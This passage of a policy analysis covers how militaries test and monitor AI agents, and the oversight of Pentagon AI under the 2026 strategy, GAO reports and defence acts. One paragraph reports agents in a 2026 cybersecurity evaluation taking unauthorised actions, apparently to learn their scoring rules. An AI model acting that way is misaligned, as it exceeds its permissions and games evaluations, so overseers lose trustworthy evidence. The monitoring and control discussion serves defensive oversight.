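To complete 90% of 50-step tasks, the agent would need a success rate of about 99.8% per step.

The formula is useful as a warning, but it predicts poorly because an agent's steps are not independent. Suppose testers record every step of many 50-step tasks and find that 99% of steps succeed. The share of tasks without errors could then be anywhere from 50%, if no task contains more than one error, to 99%, if all the errors fall in the same 1% of tasks, perhaps those with a jammed radio link.

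An early error can also invalidate later steps. An agent that misreads a map at step four of a 50-step task may plan the remaining 46 steps correctly, but for the wrong valley. Performance may also deteriorate as the task grows longer. If the success rate fell steadily from 99% at the first step to 97% at the last, the agent would complete only about 36% of tasks. If the rate stayed at 99% and the agent caught and repaired half of its errors, it would complete about 78%.

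Testing whole tasks is safer than testing single steps. As with the recogniser, 29 independent successes in a row support a claim of at least 90% reliability with 95% confidence, no matter how the steps within each task depend on each other. Those 29 tasks take 1,450 steps. Testing single steps would take about 1,420 steps without a failure to support the same claim, only about 30 fewer, and would still rely on the assumption that the steps are independent.

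Whole tasks may not be independent either. If the agent keeps its memory between trials, it may repeat an early mistake or benefit from having seen a similar task. Testers can clear the memory before each trial, but then the agent lacks the experience it would have in service. A better design starts the trials from many saved memories. Suppose a team can run 300 trials, and results from the same saved memory have a correlation of 0.2. Ten memories with 30 trials each provide about as much information as 44 independent trials, while 100 memories with three trials each provide about as much as 214.

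### Planning trials and crisis games

There is little public evidence on how agents perform in real headquarters. One figure comes from Thunderforge, a Pentagon programme that provides planning agents to the Pacific and European commands. Teams using such agents reportedly completed mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with equal or better quality. The source, *Media Monitor* (2026), summarises material promoting an e-book from Scale AI, which has a commercial interest in military AI. It attributes the test to "a leading defense research organization" without naming it, and does not give the number of teams or the method for judging quality.

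Even the 36% figure is ambiguous. A ten-hour analysis would take 6.4 hours if the agents cut the time by 36%, or about 7.4 hours if they raised the speed by 36%. Either saving could be valuable, but a short trial of mission analysis cannot show how the agents would behave after storing memories for a month, or whether their plans would work against an enemy.

Researchers also have language models make the decisions in simulated wars. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tested leading models in simulated nuclear crises and reported sophisticated reasoning. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons as well as escalation. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* examines legal risk, harm to civilians and regional bias.

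According to *WARBENCH* (2026), evaluations of military language models still rely mostly on tactical success. A model that earns points for enemy casualties or captured ground may recommend a war of attrition with heavy losses. It could also score very well with plans that no lawful commander would approve.

Crisis games can reveal dangerous tendencies cheaply and without risk to anyone, but they are weak evidence that a model is safe. If a model avoided nuclear weapons in 30 independent games, its true rate of using them could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. That limit would apply only to crises like those in the games. A model may respond differently to a written scenario than to live intelligence, and in service it would advise a person instead of playing a head of state. The games are most useful for finding situations to include in trials with real staff.

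### Narrower claims that tests can support

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record does not support broad claims about how a whole agent system will behave. They think testers could support narrower claims if the methods mature, such as that an agent is dependable for a stated role in stated conditions. Developers of driverless cars already define limits such as road type, weather and speed, then sample scenarios within them. A military might approve the naval agent to maintain the map on peacetime patrols using four named data sources, but not to recommend targets. Wartime conditions are harder to describe in advance than motorway conditions, and an enemy will try to push the agent outside its limits.

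Another claim is that the agent reaches its results in an acceptable way. A sound supply plan is less reassuring if the agent produced it by opening files it had no permission to read, or by inventing a fuel figure that happened to be right. Testers can record every query and action and check them against rules, such as "confirm the unit's position before assigning it a route". These checks work even when the agent words its answer differently each time.

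Reading thousands of such records is slow, so developers often use another language model as a judge. These judges have serious weaknesses. In the first benchmark with expert annotations, no judge did well on every type of task. Rewording a judge's instructions without changing their meaning can change its verdict. When researchers altered an agent's written reasoning but not its actions, judges' false-positive rates rose by up to 90%. Judges can therefore help people decide which records to read, but a fielding decision should not depend on their scores alone.

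In a 2026 cybersecurity evaluation, AI agents took unauthorised actions, apparently in large part to learn how the evaluators would score them. If an agent can find the scoring rules, a high score may show only that it can satisfy those rules. Testers should make the scoring software inaccessible to the agent, search the logs for attempts to find it, and include trials that look like ordinary work.

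Testers may also be able to show that software blocks certain actions whatever the agent decides. The software checks each proposed action before the agent carries it out, much as the monitor in runtime assurance keeps a drone out of a no-fly zone. For example, it could stop the agent from reassigning any unit protecting an attack within six hours of the attack's start unless an officer approves. Engineers can sometimes prove that the software enforces such a rule, but they cannot prove that an agent will "support the main attack", because nobody has translated that order into exact conditions.

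The remaining claim is that the agent's behaviour varies within known limits. Testers run the same task many times with the same model, settings, tools and starting memory, and record the agent's steps as well as the result. This gives them a baseline for judging later behaviour. If the naval agent made between five and nine radar queries an hour in almost every trial, 20 queries an hour at sea would be a reason to investigate.

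### When the evidence expires

Because some changes happen only in service, Richard and colleagues want every piece of evidence to have expiry conditions and any remaining uncertainty to have a named owner. For the naval agent, the test results might lapse after 60 days, or earlier if engineers replace the model, connect a new tool or add another agent. They might also lapse if the agent's behaviour moves outside the baseline even though nobody has changed anything, as in the case of the trawler.

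Testers can detect such a change by keeping a copy of the agent frozen when it passed its tests. They periodically give the copy a sample of the live inputs that the agent at sea receives, then compare the two sets of answers. A difference shows them where to look, but not which answer is right, since the agent at sea may have learned something useful. Some monitoring tools instead compare an agent's behaviour with its recent behaviour. They are good at detecting sudden changes but can miss a gradual decline, because the baseline declines too.

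Some changes should not require a full set of new tests. The US Food and Drug Administration lets medical device makers agree in advance on a limited range of modifications. An army could do the same with an agent, for example by allowing new map data without further approval but not new sources of intelligence. Adding another agent should reopen the assessment of the whole group, even if the new agent has passed its own tests.

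The Pentagon's strategy makes this schedule difficult to keep. In January 2026, the Department of War told CDAO to get the newest models to users within 30 days of their public release. A new model can change every step an agent takes, so most of the evidence about the old version's behaviour would no longer apply. If a proper trial with saved memories and trained officers took six weeks, users would get the new model before the results were ready. The department could shorten the trial, keep the old model in the most dangerous roles until the trial ended, or field the new one without the evidence.

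## Who decides that the evidence is enough

If troops are to get a new model within 30 days, someone has to decide whether the test results available by then are enough. Testers supply the results, but an official outside the test organisation normally decides whether to field the model. That official can judge the evidence properly only if the testers were free to report bad news.

### Independence in testing

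Suppose the army is deciding whether to field the reconnaissance drone's recogniser. The developer earns money if the army buys it. The programme manager, who runs the purchase, has a budget and a delivery date to meet. The general who will sign the decision has promised the drone to a brigade by spring. All of them may be honest and still hope to hear that the recogniser works.

Keeping testers independent of the developer protects against tests that favor the product. Developers know which scenes their model handles well, and they have already tuned it on the images they own. Testing the model on images the developers have never seen gives some protection, as does limiting what contractors may do in an operational test. But independent testers need time to understand a model that its builders know well. Early in development, when the aim is to find and fix faults, it usually makes sense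 for testers and developers to work closely together.

Making testers independent of the programme office protects against tests that fit the schedule instead of the mission. A programme manager can get a better result without falsifying anything, for example by cancelling the flights over woods because the range has no free days until June, or by recording a failure as "fixed in the next version". A US operational test agency reports to its service chief, so the programme manager cannot overrule it, but the service chief may want the drone just as much. Partly for this reason, Congress created the position of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983. The Director is a civilian outside the services, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, who reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress.

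Keeping testers independent of the fielding authority protects their findings. A general whose brigade is losing trucks to ambushes may reasonably field a recogniser that finds only 80% of armoured vehicles when the requirement was 90%. If she also controlled the test report, she might be tempted to inflate that figure. Analysts would then rely on the recogniser too much, and whoever bought the next version would start from a false figure. Even if testers can't veto her decision, an independent report keeps the 80% on record, and she accepts the risk under her own name.

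Independent testers can still be ineffective. They learn little without access to the model, money for test flights and people who understand the technology. They may also make the same mistake as the developer, for instance by relying on the same faulty simulator.

### Duties in statute and duties in policy

Some US testing duties come from acts of Congress and others from Pentagon directives, manuals and memoranda. Only Congress can repeal a statutory duty, and officials can waive one only where the statute allows it. The Pentagon can change its own policies at any time.

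The strictest statutory rules apply to major defence acquisition programmes, which the law defines mainly by cost. Such a programme cannot go beyond low-rate production until it has completed its initial operational test. The Director must approve the test plan beforehand and report afterwards whether the test was adequate and the system is effective and suitable.

| Duty | Source | Who can remove it |
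|---|---|---|
| Initial operational test of a major programme | Statute | Congress |
| Live-fire test of a complete combat system | Statute | Congress; the Secretary can waive the full-system test under set conditions |
| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Policy (Directive 3000.09) | The Pentagon, though it must tell Congress about waivers |
| Evaluation of the five principles | Policy (the operational test manual) | The Pentagon |
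| A department-wide framework for assessing AI | Statute (the defence act for fiscal 2026) | Congress |

The requirement to evaluate the five principles therefore comes from Pentagon policy. The Secretary adopted the principles by memorandum, and the manual that requires testers to evaluate them is also a Pentagon document. A later Secretary could drop either without a vote in Congress.

The statutory tests would still catch some violations of the principles. If the recogniser flagged so many tractors that a unit could not do its reconnaissance, evaluators would have to report poor effectiveness, whether or not they called it inequitable. But they could leave out a smaller disparity that harmed farmers without hindering the unit. Many AI-enabled systems also cost far too little to count as major programmes, so the strictest statutory rules may not apply to them.

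### The strategy of January 2026

In its strategy of 9 January 2026, the Department of War called for an end to "blockers" in areas including data sharing, contracting, hiring, test and evaluation, certification, and the security approvals that software needs on military networks. The more natural reading is that testing rules are themselves among the blockers, because the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". But "blockers to" testing could also mean obstacles that hold testers up.

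The strategy required the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board with authority to waive non-statutory requirements. In their ordinary meaning, those words would allow the board to excuse a programme from evaluating the five principles, but not to excuse a major programme from its initial operational test. The public text sets no criteria for a waiver and does not require the board to consult the operational test office, record its reasons or publish its decisions.

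The choice of under secretary matters for independence because the official who runs the board that can remove requirements also supervises CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office. According to GAO, the Pentagon placed CDAO under this official in August 2025; it had previously reported directly to the deputy secretary. CDAO both oversees responsible AI and, under the strategy, is responsible for speeding up seven showcase projects, including Agent Network.

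Under the strategy, the latest models should reach users within 30 days of public release, and meeting this deadline is a primary criterion for buying models. CDAO must also measure how quickly projects deploy, how much people use them and how they affect missions. Usage and mission impact will largely determine which projects keep their funding. Mission impact could include harm from errors, but the strategy does not require error rates.

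These instructions are based on a judgement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy does not define alignment, but AI researchers generally use the word for how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend, which overlaps with both the reliable and the governable principles. The judgement is given without figures and does not distinguish between a tool that drafts letters and one that suggests targets.

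### The case for speed

A fuller argument for the strategy would assume that delay leads to deaths and lost military advantage, that testing causes much of the delay, and that use in the field can replace testing beforehand. If all three are true, a commander who waits for test results sacrifices lives and military advantage for evidence that field use would have provided anyway.

Delay certainly can cost lives. A recogniser that works prevents no ambushes while it sits in a laboratory, and an enemy who fields a similar one first gains an advantage. But an early start is a benefit only if the system works. Suppose a good recogniser saves two soldiers a month. A faulty one costs three a month, because convoys stop posting lookouts, until troops discover the fault and the army withdraws it. If *p* is the chance that the recogniser is good, *t* the length of the test in months and *d* the number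 of months troops would take to discover a fault, fielding at once saves more lives on average when:

2 × *t* × *p* > 3 × *d* × (1 − *p*)

| Length of the test | Time for troops to discover a fault | Fielding at once is better if the chance of a good recogniser is above |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 month | 33% |
| 3 months | 6 months | 75% |
| 1 month | 1 month | 60% |
| 1 month | 6 months | 90% |

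The calculation somewhat favours the test because it assumes that the test always gives the right answer. Even so, it shows that people who disagree about speed should be arguing about how likely faults are and how long they stay hidden. Someone who expects most new models to work, and faults to show up quickly, should want the models in the field, while someone who expects faults to stay hidden for months should want the test. A shorter test is easier to justify, so an army can reduce delays by testing faster instead of testing less. Ender's Foundry, one of the strategy's own projects, aims to speed up AI-enabled simulation, which might help testers do this.

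The strategy does not provide the evidence needed to show that testing causes much of the delay, and it lists several other causes. If a security approval takes five months and a three-month test can run at the same time, skipping the test saves no time. People also blame tests for delays caused by faults in the product. If a test reveals that the recogniser misses vehicles in woods and engineers spend four months fixing it, the fault caused the delay. Without the test, the brigade would have received the recogniser on time but with the fault still in it.

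Testing is more likely to be the bottleneck under the 30-day rule. A commercial language model already exists when the 30 days begin, and the contract and network may also be in place, so slow testing alone could cause a missed deadline.

Use in the field provides some evidence that no test can match, because the enemy is real, the users are ordinary and the number of missions is large. If a fault occurs once in every 500 missions, a 60-mission test has only about an 11% chance of revealing it, whereas an army flying 3,000 missions a month would encounter it about six times in the first month. Monitoring in service is therefore necessary to find rare faults, however good the earlier tests were.

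However, those six failures happen in combat, and the army learns from them only if someone notices them. A crash is obvious, but when the software misses a tank, it produces no alert to investigate, and a farmer whom a patrol wrongly detained may have no way to complain. Units in the field also rarely have a comparison group, so they usually can't tell whether the software contributed to a successful month. High usage is even weaker evidence, since analysts may use a tool because an officer told them to.

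Field use can replace many tests of tools whose mistakes do little harm and are easy to see and reverse. A program that drafts maintenance schedules may be a good example, because mechanics will soon complain about a bad schedule. The case for relying on field use is much weaker for target recognition, where a mistake may kill someone and nobody may ever find out. For systems between these extremes, an army can release a new version to one unit, save the video and check samples of it for errors before a wider release. This takes longer than releasing it to every unit immediately, but it still produces evidence from real use.

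### The cuts to the operational test office

On 27 May 2025 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Director's office to cut its staff from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader). He also told it to stop any work that was redundant or not required by statute. He said that an internal review had found such work and that it slowed the delivery of good weapons.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, examined the results. GAO counted authorised civilian posts, so its figures differ from the Pentagon's totals. The number of programmes that the office had selected for oversight fell too:

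| | Before the order | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Of these, posts covering land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Programmes under oversight | 265 (fiscal 2024) | 173 (fiscal 2025) | Not given |

By these figures, the office went from about three programmes for each civilian post to almost six in June 2025. If the list had stayed at 173 programmes, the partial recovery in posts would have brought the figure down to just under four by January. Much of that improvement comes from the shorter list, since with 265 programmes the figure in January would still have been about six. GAO found that several factors led the office to shorten its list, so the staff cuts do not explain the removal of all 92 programmes.

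Average workload also understates the loss, because the people who assess weapons have different expertise. The office's action officers, who each follow particular programmes, told GAO they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They said this made troops more likely to receive weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". An undocumented shortfall is worse than a known one, because a unit that knows its recogniser fails in woods can at least post a lookout there.

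A reorganisation meant to speed up delivery slowed part of the testing. A stoppage on a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, because the contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, managed the data. The office also lost secure workspace, which hampered its oversight of classified programmes.

GAO credited the reorganisation with streamlining some processes, and its evidence of harm has limits. Much of that evidence comes from interviews with officials whose own office had shrunk. GAO did not identify a faulty weapon that reached troops because of the cuts, though one year was probably too short for such a case to emerge. The evidence still shows that the office can examine less than before.

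The instruction to stop non-statutory work also relies on the statutes covering what matters, but they cover major programmes best. Action officers worried that the services could avoid some operational and live-fire tests by buying through the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for prototypes and for technology that is nearly ready. The Pentagon is increasingly using that route. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the office needs an explicit duty to oversee such programmes. As of June 2026, the office was analysing its workforce and workload in response to questions from Congress.

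Further cuts were possible. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 would reduce the office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

### GAO's review of responsible AI

GAO's report of 14 October 2026 covered the people who are supposed to turn the principles into practice. GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon, asking each about one use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies that deal with intelligence, maps and imagery, and weapons of mass destruction. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*.

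In four of the ten cases, respondents reported no requirements that matched the department's responsible-AI tenets. Respondents for seven said that someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and the other three did not know. Six had identified operational risks and four had not. Nine of the ten organisations had set up, or begun to set up, oversight bodies in their guidance, and seven had taken steps towards oversight activities. Organisations had therefore found it easier to create oversight bodies than to set requirements for a particular system.

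These answers concern the six tenets, which describe institutional work, not the five principles. A project without a requirement matching a tenet might still have tested whether operators could switch the system off. But a missing requirement makes such a test less likely, because testers generally judge a system against its stated requirements.

GAO warned that the results do not represent the whole department. The ten cases are a small part of the 378 the Pentagon had counted, and each organisation reported on only one. Even if GAO had picked the cases at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 12% to 74%. GAO updated its case summaries to March 2026, but the survey took place before the January 2026 strategy, so the answers cannot show how the strategy changed anyone's behaviour.

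Some respondents described practical obstacles. A Marine Corps respondent said responsible-AI tools were not available on classified networks, where much of the most dangerous work takes place. An Air Force respondent said suppliers disclosed too little about the data, algorithms or characteristics of their proprietary models. Testers of the traceable principle face the same access problem.

CDAO's records listed 29 of the 64 lines of effort in the department's responsible-AI plan as unfinished in April 2026, almost four years after the plan came out. GAO also found that the Responsible AI Working Council, through which the services and agencies have worked together since 2021, did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. The operational test manual took effect in December 2024, so the council was inactive when testers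 first had to evaluate the principles. Officials from four organisations told GAO that, during the gap, they had run into problems the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, had trouble learning about other organisations' practices while building its own oversight.

The office in charge is also understaffed. A 2023 memorandum authorised ten responsible-AI posts at CDAO, including one for an ethicist, and seven were empty in February 2026. CDAO officials thought they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during the restructuring. GAO reported that, according to those officials, the division's task was to speed up the adoption of AI by building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring, while also streamlining policy barriers. Three people would struggle to do either job, and the two may conflict when a deadline is close.

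GAO recommended that CDAO address the division's staffing needs and give the council a charter setting out its roles, responsibilities and meeting schedule. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations by email. GAO listed them as open in October 2026 and will close them only after confirming what the department has done.

The Pentagon may not act quickly on recommendations it agrees with. GAO had earlier recommended that CDAO set a timeline for fully defining and identifying the department's AI workforce. The Pentagon partly agreed, and in August 2024 it planned to assign codes to the relevant jobs by September 2026. It had given GAO no further information by September 2025. In the October 2026 report, GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out such earlier recommendations.

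### What Congress has required

Congress sets Pentagon policy each year in a defence authorisation act. The act for fiscal 2026 became law in December 2025, a few weeks before the strategy. Section 1533 requires the Secretary to set up a team from several offices to assess and oversee AI models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the team must develop a department-wide framework with standards for performance, testing procedures, security requirements and compliance with the Pentagon's ethical principles.

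This gives the principles a limited basis in statute. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive the duty to produce the framework, but that duty does not include testing each drone against it. The Pentagon also still controls the principles, so a Secretary could change what compliance means by rewriting them.

Other sections of the act cover parts of the evidence. The Pentagon needs a security policy for all its AI that covers data poisoning, unauthorised access and "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. It must also set up a task force on isolated computing environments where staff can develop and experiment with AI. Before eliminating certain cyber red teams, which attack systems during operational tests, it must send Congress a certification. A separate section requires policies on testing standards for common uses of AI in the intelligence agencies,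 some of which belong to the Pentagon. Those standards must cover fairness, transparency and accountability as well as performance, so they partly overlap with the five principles.

The act for fiscal 2027 has moved more slowly. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would make the operational test office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons and military AI work as expected in realistic conditions, against enemies who adapt. The Arms Control Association noted that the Pentagon wanted to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. On 14 July a vote to begin debate on the bill in the full Senate failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026). The full House had passed its own version by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and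 Burke, 2026).

On 8 December the House Armed Services Committee released the 4,110-page final text of the FY2027 NDAA, which was not yet law. Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, reported that the House was about to take up the bill, while the Senate wanted to combine it with many others.

The final text, from the U.S. House of Representatives, includes sections on several of the test office's problems. Section 212 concerns deputy directors, whose senior posts the 2025 reorganisation eliminated, and the availability of the office's annual reports. Section 218 would change the requirement for an alternative testing route for selected programmes. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) shows a section with the same title in the Senate committee's draft. An alternative route could speed up testing without weakening it, but only if testers can still insist on the evidence needed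 for the decision.

Section 217 provides for a test and evaluation repository and regional test hubs. The House Armed Services Committee described the repository in an earlier version of the section as a record of test assets around the country, such as government, university and commercial facilities. GAO had instead pointed to the need for a government store of digital test data that would not depend on a contractor. Such a record would help a programme find a site for flight tests, but it would not have prevented the two-month loss of access to data.

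Senators have also proposed rules for commercial AI outside the defence act. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that would have the Secretary create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. Testers could learn from suppliers' reports about failures they had not thought to look for, although suppliers reporting on their own products would not be independent.

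Congress sometimes decides for itself that the evidence about a system is not enough. Section 238 of the final text would prohibit trainee pilots from operating the T-7, the Air Force's new training jet, until testing and corrective actions are complete. Congress could attach a similar condition to an AI-enabled system, and the Barrier Removal Board could not waive it.
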